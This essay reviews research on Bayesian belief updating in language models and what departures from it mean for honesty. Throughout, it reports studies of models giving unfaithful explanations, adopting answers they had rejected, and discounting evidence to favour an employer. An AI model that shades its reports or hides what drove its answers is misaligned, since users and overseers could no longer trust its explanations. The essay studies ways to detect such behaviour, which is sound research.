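The task is to recommend flights over five rounds. In each round, the model is given three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one and is then told which one the user wanted. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without special training often assume that everybody wants the cheapest option.

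The program, called the Bayesian Assistant, keeps a probability for every possible set of preferences and updates these probabilities after each choice. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on the Assistant's recommendations and another on the flights that users actually wanted. The Assistant's recommendations make better training material, even though they are sometimes wrong, especially in early rounds. This is probably because they are the best guesses that the evidence allows, while the users' true choices also depend on preferences that the model had no way of knowing yet.

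*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of the same models, mainly the versions built on Gemma 2 9B. The copy trained on the Assistant's guesses agreed with the Assistant 84% of the time, and the copy trained on true choices agreed 69% of the time. The original model's agreement was close to the 33% expected from chance.

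They then used probes to read each model's belief about the user's preferences from its activations, and put that belief into the Assistant's formula for choosing a flight. For the Bayesian-trained copy, agreement rose only from 84% to 86%, so the model was already using its beliefs almost as well as the formula could. The phrase "as Bayesian as their beliefs allow" in the title refers to this result. For the other copy, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so it had useful information that it wasn't using.

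The rest of the gap, from 86% to 100%, would then come from errors in the beliefs themselves, although Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge that some of it may come from inaccurate probes. In another test, they changed the belief inside each model and checked whether its recommendation changed when it should. The Bayesian-trained copy got this right 77% of the time and the other copy 52%, where chance is 50%.

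The title's claim is about how a reasoner acts on a belief, whereas alpha, beta, kappa and gamma describe how it forms one. A model with an alpha of 0.5 would have an overly cautious belief, but if it always chose the best flight given that belief, it would still be as Bayesian as its beliefs allow.

They shuffled the first four rounds and found that accuracy didn't change significantly, but this doesn't rule out a discount on earlier evidence. A model that relied too heavily on the latest round would rely on a different round after shuffling and do about equally well on average. A better test would check whether individual recommendations change when the order does.

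The task isn't well suited to estimating alpha either. Simulated users normally choose the flight that best fits their preferences, so a choice can rule out some sets of preferences entirely. The log-likelihood ratio between those sets and the remaining ones is then infinite. If users chose a worse flight with a known probability, the ratio would be finite.

### Measuring a remedy by coefficient

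The 54-cell design can show what a remedy does if an experimenter runs it twice, once with the remedy and once without, and fits both sets of answers together. Let R be 1 when the model has the remedy and 0 otherwise. The experimenter adds this to the regression:

R × [Δc + Δbeta × prior log-odds + (Δalpha + Δkappa × D + Δgamma × B) × log-likelihood ratio]

Each Δ is the change in one coefficient. In the example at the start of this section, the first repair would have a Δalpha of 0.4 and a Δbeta of 0, and the second would have the reverse. The terms for the prize and the named urn also need a Δ. The experimenter also has to check where each coefficient ends up, because a prompt that warns a model against overweighting its prior could overcorrect and move beta from 1.2 to 0.7.

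Both runs must use the same readout and the same correction for noise. In the earlier example, noise in the measured priors lowered a perfect Bayesian's estimated beta to 0.80. If reasoning only made the answers steadier, cutting the noise variance from 0.25 to 0.05, the estimate would rise to 0.95, and reasoning would appear to have corrected a neglect of priors that the model never had.

None of these studies reports all four coefficients before and after a remedy, and none estimates kappa or gamma. The evidence is strongest for beta, where both the forgetting rates and the letter weights moved toward their Bayesian values with reasoning. The exact answers in the protein world show that reasoning can bring alpha to 1 when the prompt states the likelihoods. The fine-tuning that removed over-reaction from Qwen3-32B's forecasts could have lowered alpha or raised beta.

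## What each bias implies for honest reasoning

People who want honest AI can mean at least three different things by honesty, and whether a departure from Bayes' rule is also a failure of honesty depends on which one they mean.

### Three standards of honesty

*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) defines an honest AI system as one that asserts only what it believes, and a truthful system as one whose statements are true. A model that believes a falsehood and repeats it is therefore honest but not truthful.

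A model's reasoning is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced its belief. Models often fail this standard. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites several studies in which models had already settled on a conclusion and then wrote reasoning that defended it.

In honest inquiry, the evidence determines the belief, whatever answer the reasoner might want. Pate and colleagues use a related distinction from psychology between reasoning toward a predetermined conclusion and reasoning toward an accurate one. *Martingale Score* likewise distinguishes honest AI from truth-seeking AI, which weighs evidence to find out what is true.

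A model can meet one of these standards and fail another:

| What the model does | Honest assertion | Faithful reasoning | Honest inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons its way to 30%, then tells the user 70% | Fails | Meets | Meets |
| Recognizes a textbook problem, then writes out a derivation it didn't use | Meets | Fails | Meets |
| Openly discounts bad news because its employer would dislike it, and believes the result | Meets | Meets | Fails |
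| Comes to believe what the user wants, and cites other reasons | Meets | Fails | Fails |

It is hard to test whether a model's assertion is honest without knowing what the model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines dishonesty as stating something the system believes is false, and incompetence as stating a falsehood it believes is true. It notes that honesty has no operational definition when researchers can't tell what a model believes.

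Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, argue that saying what one believes isn't enough to be honest. In one of their examples, a man asks his new girlfriend whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She truthfully answers that her ex has been ill for two weeks, but she went on a date with him the night before. Nejati-Mehr et al. propose that an act is honest to the extent that it gives the other person good reason to trust the speaker to cooperate.

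They also hold that trust makes sense only toward something we can treat as a person. We rely on an alarm clock, but it doesn't betray us when it fails. On this view, an AI system without agency, such as Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI", can be reliable or unreliable but not honest or dishonest. Researchers could still check whether its stated reasons match what produced its answers, but a mismatch would be a defect rather than a moral wrong.

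### The biases one at a time

Under-reaction can make a model's explanation misleading even when the model reports its confidence accurately, because the evidence it cites may have barely affected its answer. Suppose a model assigns a claim 80% probability, reads a 90%-accurate lab report supporting it, and has an alpha of 0.1. It moves to 83%, where Bayes' rule gives 97%, and writes, "I put this at 83% because of the lab report." If the lab then withdraws the report, a reader who believed this explanation and gave the report its full weight would expect the model to drop to 36%, but it would return to 80%.

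The same model could have written that it gave the report little weight. Its answer would still be wrong, but its reasoning would be faithful. Another model might work out 97% and report 83% to look cautious, which fails honest assertion. All three cases have an alpha of 0.1, so we can't tell from the coefficient which standard, if any, the model failed.

Base-rate neglect is usually a mistake rather than a deception. Suppose one person in 100 has a disease, and a test is 90% accurate for both the sick and the healthy. After a positive result, the chance of disease is about 8%. A model with a beta of 0 ignores the base rate and tells the patient 90%, which is also its own estimate. For rare conditions, this bias produces alarming overestimates, even though the model has no reason to prefer them.

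A model that tells the patient 90% may still be making a culpable mistake. Evans and colleagues call a statement a "negligent falsehood" if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system could feasibly have known this. Feasibility depends on the information the system had and on what AI can do at the time. Reasoning models can now compute exact posteriors from stated probabilities, so the mistake is harder to excuse than it would have been a few years ago.

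Prior-consistent weighting produces arguments for a conclusion the model already holds. Suppose a model assigns an 80% probability to the claim that a drug works, then reads two equally good trials, one for the drug and one against it. With a kappa of −0.5, the probability rises to 89%, and the model might criticize the negative trial for having few patients. If the probability had started at 20%, the same trials would have lowered it to 11%, and the model might have criticized the positive trial for the same reason.

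The complaint could be true of both trials, but it is suspicious because the model applies it only to the one it disagrees with. A researcher can check this by swapping the two trials' results while keeping their methods the same. If the model then makes the complaint about the other trial instead, the complaint wasn't the real reason for the discount.

Asymmetric updating comes closest to motivated reasoning because the error depends on which outcome the reasoner prefers. Suppose two copies of a model start at 50% on whether the drug works. One works for the drug's maker and the other for a competitor, and each prefers the outcome that helps its employer. Both read the same 80%-accurate negative trial. With a gamma of −0.5, the first copy drops only to 33%, while the second drops to 20%, as Bayes' rule requires.

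A reasoner might have some excuse for letting a prior affect how it reads a source, because a prior contains information about the world. That excuse doesn't apply to a wish, since wanting a drug to work gives no information about whether it does.

### Whether under-reaction and base-rate neglect concern honesty

One could argue that only prior-consistent weighting and asymmetric updating bear on honesty. Under-reaction and base-rate neglect don't depend on which conclusion the model favors, so a user who knows their size can correct for them. If alpha is 0.5, for example, the user can double every change in log-odds. But to correct for a negative kappa, the user has to know which side the model started on, and to correct for a negative gamma, which side it favored.

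There are good objections to this. The lab report example shows that under-reaction can make an explanation unfaithful. Base-rate neglect can also count as dishonest according to Nejati-Mehr and colleagues, who argue that a negligent falsehood, even an unintended one, gives the listener a reason for distrust because the speaker lacked adequate evidence or ignored how much the listener had at stake. They also allow for dishonest acts that deserve no blame, so calling an overclaim dishonest in their sense doesn't accuse the model of scheming.

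A kappa or gamma below 0 can also be less worrying than it looks. Good reasons to distrust a source can justify discounting contrary evidence from it somewhat, and even asymmetric updating is very different from lying.

Evans and colleagues suggest a test for lies that compares many situations that differ slightly from the actual one. A falsehood counts as a lie if the speaker's statements across those situations follow the speaker's interests very closely and the facts very little. An experiment that varies the prize and the evidence separately is a small version of this test. With an even prior, 80%-accurate signals and a gamma of −0.5, reversing the signal changes the model's log-odds by 2.08, three times the 0.69 change from moving the prize to the other claim. Even with a gamma of −1, when the model ignores bad news completely, the two effects are only equal, at 1.39 each. Evans and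 colleagues note that people's self-serving biases are weak versions of the same pattern, and they don't want to call all of them lying.

The claim seems right about honest inquiry, which prior-consistent weighting and asymmetric updating undermine most directly. But it is wrong about faithful reasoning, which depends on what the model writes about its evidence. We can't tell from any of the four coefficients whether a model's assertions are honest, because a model can sincerely believe a badly updated probability.

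This last point matters for anyone who wants to make AI safe by training it to say only what it believes. Evans and colleagues point out that a system that would benefit from saying something false can obey such a rule by coming to believe the falsehood. Training could accidentally encourage this if it rewarded both honesty and certain false statements. Asymmetric updating would be a mild version, in which the model's beliefs drift toward what it would benefit from saying and it then reports them sincerely.

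Nejati-Mehr and colleagues reply that this problem comes from defining honesty too narrowly. They imagine a detective who wants secrets from a flat-earth society that uses a lie detector. He takes a pill that makes him believe the earth is flat, passes the test sincerely, and gets his old beliefs back when he leaves. His statement was honest on its own, but it was part of a larger deception, and an honest agent wouldn't have taken the pill.

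The reply works for the detective because he had a plan, but it works less well for a model that acquired its bias in training, since the model may never have decided to deceive anybody. In that case there would be no earlier dishonest act to forbid, and the developer would have to find the bias by measuring how the model updates its beliefs.

### Answers that models reject and then use

A model may evaluate evidence correctly and then fail to use its evaluation. Kawada and Kellis tested this with logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists many conditions, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the model must choose true or false for every variable so that all the conditions hold. Finding a solution is hard, but checking a proposed one only requires going through the list.

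Twelve open models did two tasks in separate trials. In one, the model judged whether a proposed solution to a puzzle was valid and could write out its working. In the other, a user or a tool proposed the same solution and the model had to solve the puzzle. All the proposals considered here broke at least one of the puzzle's conditions.

Eleven of the models rejected 90% to 100% of these proposals when asked to judge them, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. Yet when the models solved the puzzles, they adopted 93% to 100% of the proposals they had rejected. Qwen3-32B rejected every proposal and then adopted them all. Most puzzles had several valid solutions, so a model could have offered a different one, but the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models never did.

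The rejection rates probably overstate how well the models can check proposals. This version of the judging task contained only invalid proposals, so a model that always answered "invalid" would have scored 100%. Kawada and Kellis also asked about individual conditions, using both valid and invalid cases. On those questions, eleven models had a balanced accuracy of 67% to 100% and Llama-3.1-8B had 53%, where guessing gives 50%. Some models can therefore clearly check the proposals, but others can do so only partly.

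The results also don't establish that the models knowingly gave wrong answers. A model that rejects a proposal in one conversation has no memory of this in another, and it may not have checked the proposal again. The same paper's results on physics and biology problems give some evidence that models skip this check. The models could use up to 4,096 tokens of working on those problems, but ten of the twelve typically used 33 or fewer. Gemma-4-31B, which typically used more, adopted wrong proposals 45% of the time in the third of its answers with the least working and 21% in the third with the most.

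The behavior fits the definition of a negligent falsehood better than a lie, because the model could have found the error but apparently didn't look. Sadhu and colleagues found a gap between GPT-5-mini's labels for new facts and its conclusions, a pattern they call "know-but-don't-output". This gap is harder to explain as negligence, because the model gave both answers in the same turn.

### Sound probabilities and distorted choices

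Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, found a similar gap between the probabilities models state and the investments they choose. Eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid or lost $10. A good stock paid off 75% of the time and a bad one 25%. Each model played 100 games of six rounds, and the stock stayed good or bad throughout each game.

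If p is the probability that the stock is good, its expected payoff is 10p − 5 dollars, which beats the bond only when p is above 0.8. If p starts at 0.5, it rises to 0.75 after one good payoff and 0.90 after two. A model that maximizes its expected payoff should therefore buy the stock only when good payoffs outnumber bad ones by at least two.

Before each choice, the model saw a picture of something such as a successful marriage proposal or a losing sports team, and described the memories the picture brought to mind. The instructions said the picture had nothing to do with the investment. After the choice, the model learned what the stock had paid and stated the probability that the stock was good.

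Pleasant pictures made the models buy the stock more often. Zheng sorted the pictures into ten groups from most negative to most positive, and each step up raised stock purchases by 1.68 percentage points. The headline effect of 16.8 points is ten times this figure, but the lowest and highest groups are only nine steps apart, so the difference between them is about 15 points. Each step raised the models' stated probability that the stock was good by only 0.03 points, which isn't statistically different from zero. Those probabilities averaged 49%, compared with a Bayesian average of 50%.

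The order of events could explain part of the contrast. The models chose right after seeing the picture but stated their probability only after learning the payoff, by which time any effect on their beliefs might have faded. When Zheng asked for the probability first, the picture did affect it slightly, but the choices still responded to pictures much more than the stated probabilities could explain.

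Even without pictures, the models' choices differed greatly from the ones their probabilities implied. Risk-seeking could explain some of that difference, since the 0.8 threshold assumes that a model maximizes its average payoff. It wouldn't explain why, at the same stated probability, the models bought the stock more often after a pleasant picture. This effect of the pictures was weaker in the GPT-5 models.

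A researcher who used only the stated probabilities would find an alpha and a beta close to 1 and might conclude that the model reasons well. But its investment advice would still depend partly on a picture. The experiment can't show whether the models would have mentioned the picture's influence, because they could answer only "stock" or "bond". An explanation that cited only the stock's past payoffs would have been unfaithful.

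The result also makes it less clear what the models believed. Evans and colleagues suggest that a system's beliefs should predict what it does when it acts competently, and should correspond to the computations that cause its behavior. By that standard, a stated probability that has little effect on the model's choice might be only part of what the model believes. The model would then report a near-Bayesian number while something else guided its actions, and it would be hard to assess whether its assertions were honest.

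### Looking for motivated reasoning in activations

If written reasoning can hide what produced an answer, a researcher might find the real cause in the model's internal activations. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tried this with Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, three small open models.

Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer the model appeared to have given already, or a tag in the prompt that marked an option as correct. Mirtaheri and Belkin called a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, resistant if it kept its own answer, and aligned if it would have chosen the hinted option anyway. They kept only responses whose written reasoning didn't mention the hint. The apparent earlier answer produced the most switches, which is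 consistent with other experiments in which models were reluctant to abandon a visible answer.

They then trained probes to recognize motivated responses from the activations. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes ranked a random motivated response above a random response of another kind 65% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These early probes distinguished motivated responses from aligned ones about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the complete reasoning. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, though only slightly for Llama.

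Mirtaheri and Belkin also used probes to identify which option the hint had named. In one example, with an expert's hint to Qwen3-8B, a probe was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing in the middle of the reasoning, then reached 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But the probes could also identify the hinted option when the model didn't follow the hint, so finding the hint in the activations doesn't show that it influenced the answer.

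The study is good evidence of unfaithful reasoning, because the hint changed the answer and the written reasoning didn't mention it. It is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning in the usual sense, because an expert's opinion is evidence and a model may be right to follow it. Suppose a model assigns a 55% probability to option A and 45% to option B, and an expert who is right 80% of the time picks B. Bayes' rule raises the probability of B to 77%, so the model should switch. If it switched for that reason, it would meet the standard of honest inquiry, and its only failure would be leaving the expert out of its explanation.

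The early probes may also be detecting something other than a motive. A model is more likely to switch if it was unsure of its own answer, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting uncertainty, or a disagreement between the hint and the model's first guess. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes use and whether those features cause the behavior. They could rule out sensible updating by telling the model that the hinted option was chosen at random. Any switch toward that option would then be an error, though not necessarily a motivated one.

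### From a pattern to an intention

Several processes could produce a gamma of −0.5, and some don't involve a preference for any answer. When Cheng and colleagues prompted large models to update in a motivated way, or with particular values of alpha and beta, the models largely produced the patterns the theories predict. A model that follows an instruction can therefore have the same coefficients as one with a preference for a certain answer.

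Training can have a similar effect. Zheng fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o-mini on invented positive restaurant reviews and another on negative ones. The first then bought the stock 51% of the time and the second 42%. Positive restaurant reviews don't seem to give the model a reason to want the stock to succeed. *Martingale Score* also avoids attributing a motive, since it defines entrenchment as a statistical property rather than an individual tendency.

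Changing the model's goal and its opportunities to influence decisions would give better evidence of an intention. Suppose a model acting as an analyst for a drug company discounts negative trials. If it does so to serve the company's interest, the bias should reverse when the model works for a competitor and disappear when its report can no longer affect anyone's decision. If the model only has a habit of praising drugs, the bias would remain in both cases.

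It would be stronger evidence that the model is pursuing a conclusion if it found another way to reach it when the first was blocked. To test this, an experimenter could certify the quality of every negative trial, so that the model can no longer dismiss them as unreliable. A model with a fixed tendency to discount bad news would then update correctly or keep making the same error. A model pursuing a favorable report might start calling the trials irrelevant, or stop looking for new ones. A single regression coefficient can't capture such a change of method.

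An experimenter could also check whether the model holds a more accurate belief than the one it reports. An analyst might tell the company that the drug has a 60% chance of working but bet as though the chance were 30%. If this gap appears only when the company benefits, it suggests that the analyst is shading its reports. If the analyst's bets also imply 60%, it may believe its own report, which would point to a failure of inquiry rather than assertion.

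Asking the model why it discounted the trials is less useful. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that an action is intentional under a description if the agent could give that description in answer to "why?" A language model's answer may only follow from what it has already done. Kawada and Kellis found in one experiment that Llama-3.1-8B adopted a proposed answer on 28 of 60 problems and afterward called the proposed answer correct on 29. When they altered its activations so that it adopted none, it afterward called all 60 incorrect. In both conditions, it had called 58 of the 60 correct before answering. The model may have been comparing the proposal with the answer it had just given, but its later verdict clearly did not show what had caused the decision.

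The most direct test would alter the part of the activations that represents the goal. Kawada and Kellis ran a comparable test on how models check arithmetic. The last digit of a proposed answer sometimes shows that the answer is wrong, and a probe could detect from the activations whether the digit fitted, with 84% accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B and 75% in Gemma-4-E4B. Changing this feature altered Gemma's decisions but had almost no effect on Llama's, even though the probe was more accurate on Llama. A probe that finds a preference would need the same follow-up. If researchers reversed which outcome the activations represent as preferred, without changing the prompt, and the model then began to discount the opposite kind of news, that would be evidence that the preference was causing the bias.
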